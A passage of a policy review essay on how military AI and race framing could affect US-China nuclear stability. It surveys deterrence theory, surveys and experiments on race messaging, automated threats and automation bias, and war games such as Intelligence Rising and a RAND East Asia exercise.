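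Attacks on communications add to the pressure. Stokes argues that AI could improve both a country's command networks and its ability to disrupt its rival's, so leaders in a crisis may feel that they must use their forces or lose them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that if a cyberattack had already crippled one side without its knowledge, both sides could enter a war expecting to win. All of this could happen without any AI deciding to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes escalation as something that could emerge when automated systems interact with people who have incomplete information and feel pressed to respond.

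The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its senior commanders with a system called Perimeter. According to most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter did not use AI in the modern sense, but it shows why a government might deliberately give up some control.

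Horowitz argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, a government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable has the most reason to loosen its control over them, and its rival then has more reason to fear an accident.

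### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed the threat to retaliatory forces on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Lalwani listed three ways to defeat such forces: destroy them all at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles. AI could help with the first by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. The attacker might not need nuclear weapons. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, ubiquitous sensors, AI that processes their data and precise conventional missiles could together put mobile nuclear forces at risk.

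A formula that Tan uses to contrast an AGI race with a nuclear standoff shows why tracking matters so much. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(cost of striking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 by striking and another 1,000 if the rival retaliates. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of disarming the rival, the prize must be worth more than 1,002 to justify it. At 90 per cent the threshold falls to about 112, and at 99 per cent to about 11. Tan argues that a more destructive war raises the threshold and so favours restraint. But this effect weakens quickly as the chance of disarming the rival approaches certainty.

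It is very hard for an attacker to be certain of finding all of a rival's missile submarines at the same moment. Winter-Levy notes that seawater blocks nearly all radar, that submarines are quiet and that the oceans are getting noisier. By his account, one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor may be enough for retaliation. The defender can also use decoys and jamming, and China and Russia can place their own sensors around the nearby waters where their submarines generally operate. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

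Submarines may not always be able to hide. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. New submarines might not be ready in time to counter such a change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020 and due for completion in 2031. Decoys and changes of route can be introduced much faster, which favours Winter-Levy's view unless progress is very abrupt.

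An attacker would also have to trust its own AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Such doubt is stabilising, because a leader who suspects a mistake has good reason not to strike. But the defender cannot see that doubt and knows only that its rival is building better sensors. Stokes reports that Chinese experts already worry about these sensors. Assurances that American officers control them would not help, since China would have more to fear from a system that worked as intended.

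### Better warning and fewer mistakes

The same sensors could also prevent a war. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Software that combined more sources of evidence might not have raised the alarm. But fewer false alarms also make each alarm more convincing, as the warship example suggests, and an officer who had never seen the system fail would have found it harder to dismiss the warning.

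AI may reduce errors of other kinds. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that can pause an attack if they detect civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. If these systems work as designed, fewer strikes will hit unintended targets, and governments will have fewer incidents to explain. CNAS suggested in 2021 that AI might improve intelligence, making it easier for leaders to judge military power and foresee how a war would end. But it also noted that armed forces are moving their capabilities into software, which is harder to assess.

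Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions, and that it could help monitor arms-control agreements. It is less clear that removing emotion would favour peace, because fear of nuclear war helps make deterrence work. CNAS observes that programs playing strategy games act without fear or loss aversion, and that some have shown superhuman aggressiveness.

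Awareness of the risks may make states more cautious. Horowitz notes that armed forces are often conservative about new technology and that leaders who see the dangers may keep people in charge of warning and attack. Such caution seems most plausible for a state with secure retaliatory forces, which gains little from responding faster.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why a state might find loose control useful as well as dangerous. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a state can more believably threaten to do something that might get out of hand. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

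Suppose that each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and that a disputed island is worth 5 to the defender and 3 to the challenger. Nobody would believe that the defender would accept a loss of 100 to save 5. But it could take a step that carries a 4 per cent risk of war, such as sending its fleet into the disputed waters. The expected loss is 4, which the defender is willing to accept and the challenger is not, so the challenger should back down. In Winter-Levy's phrase, the "balance of nerves" decides such contests more than the balance of power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can always threaten moves that raise the risk of nuclear escalation or of an accident when it cares enough about an issue.

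Autonomous weapons could create that kind of risk. If a state announced that its coastal defences would fire on their own when ships came too close, a rival could no longer count on an officer holding fire. CNAS's 2021 paper treats it as a problem that commanders who use such systems in a crisis limit their own options, but by Schelling's reasoning this is a bargaining advantage. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

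The tactic only works if the rival can end the danger by giving way. Ships can withdraw from coastal defences, but a concession does not help if the danger comes from a drone that nobody can recall. A government with a reputation for loose control can also easily pass off deliberate attacks as accidents. In the earlier example, a warship's defences have a 20 per cent chance of firing without an order. If the other government comes to suspect such a pretence and raises its prior estimate of a deliberate order from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance it assigns to a shot having been ordered rises from 36 to 68 per cent, and calling the shot an accident no longer calms the crisis even when it is true.

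A state therefore has reason to appear fully in control of its military AI in peacetime and somewhat less in control in a crisis. Its rival knows this, so it has reason to doubt the state's apparent level of control in both situations.

### Why human control is hard to prove

Even a state that wants to reassure its rival has little evidence to show that it controls its military AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port, but Stokes points out that they reveal much less about software. An uncrewed aircraft could look the same from outside whether a remote pilot controls every manoeuvre or the aircraft chooses its own targets.

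Inspectors could board a ship and confirm that its defences wait for an officer's approval, but a later software update could remove that step, perhaps within minutes of their departure. To check properly, they would have to examine the code and re-examine it after each update. But the code could also reveal what the system treats as a threat, which signals it ignores and how to deceive it. A navy that let a rival study the code to verify its officers' control would also be helping the rival defeat the ship. Missiles are easier to verify because inspectors can count them without learning how to stop them.

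Stokes describes two opposite tendencies in China. The Communist Party insists on political control of the armed forces, so commanders may distrust an AI whose decisions they cannot explain. But the same insistence could lead the party to trust programmable machines more than people. An American analyst who knew only that Beijing values control could not tell which tendency would prevail.

Public promises, such as the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, cannot prove how a system works. Horowitz suggests a more modest step, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would give the two armed forces a forum for sharing information about the deployment of such systems. That would not prove that a human was in charge, but it might help an observer estimate how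 often accidents occur. In the warship example, an accurate estimate prevents mistaken retaliation.

### Preventive attack

Proof of control would do even less to reassure a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would not wait for a rival to gain that advantage. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has a strong motive to stop it by force, even at great risk. The government has this motive whether or not the rival's engineers can control the system, because the rival's leaders could use a controlled system against others, and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone.

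Hendrycks and colleagues think this motive could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no power bids for dominance because each knows that others would sabotage the attempt. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and that the right measures could make those threats stabilising. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works because the victim can retaliate afterwards, whereas the loser of an AGI race may be unable to. The proposal partly addresses this problem by threatening punishment before the race is won.

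Rendall and colleagues accept that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over superintelligence. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

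The first of these doubts may not last. In 2024 the commission that heard Stokes's testimony recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which suggests that some in Washington take the prospect seriously. Rendall and colleagues themselves add that governments have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for the two countries to fight.

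Timing an attack, or the threat of one, is also difficult because a state would have to judge how close its rival was to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. A government might attack a programme that was years from success, or wait too long, in which case the threat of sabotage would have failed to deter its rival.

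Lalwani and Winter-Levy give a reason to doubt the argument's premise. They argue that a rival's lead in AI will not necessarily allow it to dominate a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. China could fall far behind and still make an attack on its territory or government too dangerous to attempt. A government confident that its submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack would therefore have little reason to start a preventive war over AI. A government that feared losing them would have much more reason to do so, and being told that the winner of the race will take everything would not reassure it.

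## Experiments on racing, race messages and automated weapons

A government told that the winner of the AI race will take everything may accept more risk, or it may keep to its existing plans. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by randomly assigning who hears which message, but very few have done so for AI. Most experiments change the facts of the competition, or who controls a weapon, but not how the competition is described.

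### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a game much like the formal models. They paired strangers online, and each ran a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.

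The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 point each; if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

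These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than the rival. The following table shows the player's expected points under these rules in a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

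A single unsafe choice wins the race and hardly raises the risk, even in the most dangerous version. The follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model is similarly tempted to overtake a careful leader by taking less care.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent Polish. The researchers did not seek out people with experience of AI development or government.

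The researchers publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. Someone who played that way in the 90 per cent group and won would lose everything about half the time. In a 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. Players therefore responded to the danger, but not to the difference between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk.

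The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. A player with an even chance of choosing unsafe development after an opponent's safe move would have a 65 per cent chance after an unsafe one.

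The evidence for this link is weaker in the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own underlying tendency to play unsafe. In that model, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. The researchers also warn against interpreting the link as causal, because they did not assign opponents' moves at random.

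The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. In one of the two full specifications, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). In the other, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, the effect was a little smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). These estimates apply only when both players had just chosen safe development. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. A safer conclusion is that falling behind may tempt previously careful people to take risks.

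The researchers also simulated a population of players who follow simple rules, such as always playing safe or copying the opponent's last move. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, the best rule was to always play unsafe. At 60 per cent, it was to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90 per cent it was to start safe and then copy. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern in the data, but it adds only modest support because it fitted best when the players' success barely influenced which rules spread.

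The experiment's main limitation for the dispute about race framing is that every participant was in the same race. The instructions told all of them that they were competing for "technological supremacy", which was accurate within the game because the winner took nearly everything. Nobody played the same game under a neutral description, so the experiment tests racing rather than race framing. Nobody played without a rival either, so it shows how people behaved in a rivalry but not how much the rivalry reduced their caution.

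The experiment also made careless winners lose only their own earnings, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a careless winner harms everyone. Participants therefore had reason to fear a rival's speed but not a rival's accidents, and people who worry about AI races usually worry about both.

### Messages about an arms race

Survey experiments come closer to testing the framing, because they change what people read. The main example comes from GovAI (2019), the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. All of them first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China spending billions on AI for uses such as autonomous weapons and command systems. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups also read one of three short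 news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The war-risk article warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

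Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their two ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

Neither the nationalist article nor the common-humanity article had a detectable effect on either answer. The war-risk article lowered support for military investment, but the size of the effect is unclear. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter that describes the experiment, puts the fall at 27 per cent, while the GovAI executive summary says that support "slightly decreases". The two would be consistent if the figure were 0.27 of a point on an agreement scale.

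An article urging Americans to stay ahead of China did not make them more supportive of an arms build-up. This is weaker evidence against the critics of race framing than it first appears, because the control group had also read an opening sentence saying that an arms race was beginning. The experiment compares different arguments about that race, so it would miss any effect of the opening sentence itself. The statement about military investment also reminded every respondent of the danger, which may have reduced the nationalist article's effect.

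The groups were also fairly small, with about 500 people in each, so the survey would usually miss an effect smaller than about an eighth of a standard deviation. An effect that size would be minor for someone who reads one article, but it could matter for officials who hear the same message every week.

In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents to rate American AI research and others to rate Chinese research. About 46 per cent rated American research as above average or the best in the world, and 52 per cent rated Chinese research that highly. By most measures of the time, China was not ahead, and the formal models suggest that such a mistake would be harmful if officials shared it.

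Later surveys mostly ask about the competition without randomly varying how they describe it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported on a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent did not. Support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked them to suppose that another country was developing such weapons. This 14-point rise is larger than any effect of the nationalist article, but Gallup changed the supposed facts, not the wording. People who want to match a rival's weapons are responding to the rival, as defenders of competition would expect. The same people also seem to have answered both questions, and a follow-up like this can lead people to think they should change their answer.

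Americans appear less willing to give up regulation for the sake of a lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. A March 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters found much the same when the possible downside was that American companies would become less competitive. A very strong framing effect would be hard to reconcile with these answers, since the 2026 question explicitly raised the prospect of losing to China. The polls cannot rule out a smaller effect, because they did not randomly assign some voters to a question that did not mention China.

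American support for leading in AI is nonetheless high. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent of the 2,000 Americans surveyed gave US leadership the highest possible importance rating. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent thought it was not too important or not at all important for the country to lead.

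RAND also found that people who knew AI better cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. Its researchers infer that many Americans want their country to lead because the technology is promising, but worry about China because of how they view that country more broadly. If race talk were the main source of both attitudes, one might expect people who follow AI closely to score higher on both. The finding is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people who use AI a great deal may still hear little about geopolitics.

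Two recent studies include Chinese respondents, but neither fills this gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China. In this method, people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, and their choices show which features matter. Respondents tended to prefer safety to innovation, but the packages contained no message about a race. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine places, including China, Taiwan and the United States, to compare support for different military uses of AI. Researchers could add a race message to either design quite easily. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that they planned to survey Chinese respondents about cooperation with the United States.

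All of these surveys measure opinions about policy, so even a large effect would not show whether an engineer who has read about a race runs fewer tests.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

Other experiments concern the second claim, that beliefs about a rival's control over its military AI affect stability. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested Schelling's idea that a threat becomes more believable when whoever makes it gives up some control. They circulated the work a year earlier as *Out of the Loop*.

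The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

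Schwartz and Horowitz ran two studies on the British public and one on members of Parliament (MPs). The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Outcome | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | 9 points lower |
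| Believed chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, the share of people who strongly opposed an attack rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Its text stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study removed that sentence, which made the two threats less starkly different, and the effect on support for an attack was no longer significant.

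The MPs thought the automated threat no more likely to end in nuclear war than the non-automated one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The study's design could also have contributed. Because so few MPs took part, each saw both versions, and someone who reads two nearly identical threats may feel that the answers ought to differ. Other research suggests that such designs are usually sound, but the sample was only 117 and the results were mixed, so the finding needs to be replicated.

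The public's answers also fit Schelling's theory less well than they first appear to. In that theory, a threat should make NATO back down to the extent that attacking adds to the danger. In the first study, automation raised people's estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked and by about 13 points if it did not. Automation therefore left the danger added by an attack roughly unchanged, which gave people who weighed only that added danger no new reason to back down. People may have backed down because the whole situation frightened them more.

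The public's higher estimate of accident risk may matter as much for stability as any gain in bargaining power. If leaders shared the public's view, an automated system would make them feel less safe even after a concession. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of people still supported an attack. Automating a threat might help a government win some confrontations but make the others more dangerous.

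In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm who or what controls the weapons. A real government would have to guess, as deterrence theory suggests, and that is the hardest part of the problem. The country in the scenario is also Russia, which, unlike China and the United States, has not publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The experiments show that beliefs about control can change what people are willing to risk, but they provide little evidence about what American and Chinese leaders would believe about each other.

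### Whether a human check amounts to control

Human approval is weak evidence that a government controls its weapons if the person approving simply does what the machine recommends, yet governments often cite it as proof. Researchers call this excessive trust "automation bias." Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and treats it as the chief risk of human-machine teams.

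Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people defer in a simple military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples were limited to city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, whose markings were partly or wholly hidden.

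In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI system was about 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who learn enough to trust the technology before they learn where it fails.

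These percentages count every changed answer, including those where the advice was right, so they are not error rates. In most rounds participants kept their first answer, so they were not simply approving whatever the machine proposed. But they were not a reliable check on it either. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing between two options would give 2.5. A person who cannot do the task unaided has little basis for overruling a machine. Trained crews would do better, and in the experiment people with perfect practice scores changed their answers less often.

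Describing the AI system as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points. If competition leads armed forces to field systems before testing is complete, operators who know this may still trust them almost as readily as finished ones. Human operators would then not make up for the missing tests.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are suitable participants because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there is no reason to expect such personnel to respond differently. This is plausible for the basic tendency but less so for its size, since participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. The main results also pool the nine countries, so they do not show whether Chinese and American operators would differ. The results do suggest that a rival learns very little from a promise of human approval unless it also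 knows how much time the human has and how well trained that person is.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

None of these experiments changes how the competition is described while keeping the competition itself the same. An experiment that did so would give two groups the same decision, such as whether to field a targeting system with a third of its tests unfinished. Each group would read a briefing that states how far behind the rival is, how likely the system is to fail, what the country gains by fielding it first and what it keeps if it comes second. Only one group's briefing would describe the situation as a race that one country will win. The researchers would record a choice, such as how many tests each participant waives, instead of agreement with a statement.

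They would also ask participants how close and how hostile they think the rival is. People who read the word "race" may assume that the rival is closer than the briefing says. If so, the framing has changed their beliefs, which is the first link in the causal chain. If the groups made different decisions but gave the same estimates, the framing would be affecting decisions in some other way, perhaps by making caution look disloyal.

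A second change would test the defenders' view at the same time. Half of each group could read that the rival is two months behind, and the other half that it is two years behind. The researchers could then compare the effect of the wording with the effect of how far behind the rival is.

The participants should be people in both countries who make such decisions, including commanders, procurement officials and executives who approve the release of AI models. Recruiting enough of them would be difficult. If half of one group would waive the tests and 60 per cent of the other would, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz made do with 117 MPs by showing each of them both versions. That would work badly in a framing experiment, because anyone who read two briefings that differed only in their talk of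 a race would guess the purpose.

Researchers could start by running experiments on members of the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 paired experiments, in which elites generally responded to changes in a scenario much as the public did, though the MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study were a partial exception. The cheapest first step would be to rerun the race game with the same payoffs for everyone, but remove the words "race", "competitor" and "supremacy" from the instructions given to half of the participants.

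Even a well-designed study of officials would probably understate the effect of race framing. American officials have heard this language since at least 2017, so those who read the neutral briefing would already have been exposed to it. The experiment would measure only what one more exposure adds to the effect of all the earlier ones.

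## War games of AI races and US-China crises

A survey experiment records one answer, but in a war game an opponent or a facilitator responds to each decision, and the players have to deal with the results. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, lists four elements of a war game: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

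War games are good at revealing possibilities that people had not thought of. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Huh Wong quotes Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Games are much worse at showing how likely those possibilities are, because designers choose the starting point and the rules, and a few players make all the decisions. If 30 of 40 games ended in war, the reason might be that war is likely, that the rules reward attacking, or that players who know the game ends at five o'clock take chances that a president would not. A war game's results are therefore hypotheses about how people might behave and why.

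### Forty-three races to transformative AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, and in it every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams commit to their choices at the same time and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

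*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies in these games often told governments how much safety mattered while neglecting it themselves. They spent most of their research effort on capabilities, then hurried to catch up on safety shortly before deployment. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Some players paused earlier, before anyone had a system ready to deploy, and this often led to better outcomes.

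This is weaker evidence that racing increases risk-taking than it looks, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. Teams often reached transformative AI in the final turn, when waiting meant ending the game without the prize. A real company that waits six months can still deploy afterwards. The players also faced no real harm if the story ended badly.

The rules make a close finish dangerous because teams that deploy in the same turn each roll separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to make the game end badly. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance that all were safe would be 49 per cent with two systems and only 34 per cent with three. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner can cause a disaster.

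In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. Some attacks were cyber operations, others used military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The runner-up feared that the leader's dominance and values would become permanent, and it sometimes attacked even when the leader had been very careful about safety. Proof that the leader controlled its AI would not have removed that fear. In other games, a government attacked partly because companies in the leading country had neglected safety, so better control might have helped.

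Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires governments to agree beforehand that each will keep its autonomy, whoever builds the system first. In the terms of the formal models, such an agreement raises the loser's share of the prize. Race framing would make this agreement harder to imagine, because the framing implies that the loser gets nothing. The agreement would also be hard to enforce, since the winner could break it after building the system.

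The game's designers had a large influence on these results. Three of them also ran the game, recalled what had happened and wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early. Players often defected from AI treaties, but under an optional rule the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wished to defect, which may have given some players the idea.

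Players also brought their own views to the games. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the players representing China acted fairly consistently to reduce catastrophic risk, and that games usually went badly after the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. They also found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. These patterns probably reflect what the players thought of the two governments more than how either would behave.

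### Who decides and who is in the field

Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a game about a future conflict in East Asia and reported on it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated the region, three opponents (the United States, Japan and South Korea) were trying to hold it in check, and every country had autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves. The two sides used people and machines in opposite ways:

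| Side | Mostly makes the decisions | Mostly in the field | RAND's view of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan | People | Machines | Escalation less likely, mistakes less costly |
| China | Machines | People | Escalation more likely, mistakes more costly |

In the game, the United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI command system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on that system. The Americans and Japanese then set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. According to RAND, players used such settings to signal resolve, but China only watched.

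China's AI next ordered a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was baffled, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

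RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. A blockade and a submarine campaign leave people time to think, and the first deadly move came from the side where people made the decisions. China may have thought it safe to destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft because nobody would die, but its opponents thought the losses justified sinking a crewed submarine.

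The blockade is the move most relevant to perceived control. The Americans could not work out what the AI's order was meant to achieve, so it neither intimidated nor reassured them. Keeping people in charge also put the United States and Japan at a disadvantage, because they were reacting while China chose when to escalate. A government that learned this from the game might remove people from the decisions, which would make a real crisis harder to control.

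According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts in a later game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China rejected or broke them. They expected the rules to reduce accidents and unwanted escalation by algorithms. This was their judgement, though, and nobody has measured how many accidents such rules would prevent.

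### An accident near the Taiwan Strait

Doubt about a machine's reliability is central to the claim about perceived control. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) varied the reasons for such doubt in a war game with 214 national security experts. In 48 teams, they played senior American officials advising the president.

The game is set in 2026, with Chinese militia boats crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The group's commander asks for permission to use a new AI defence system, which can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. Full autonomy would make the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. The president's priorities are, in order, protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation.

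Each team read that the system had assessed threats in tests with either 95 to 99 per cent or 70 to 85 per cent accuracy. Each team's crew was either well trained or had mostly basic, computer-based training. The teams each recommended rules for using the system.

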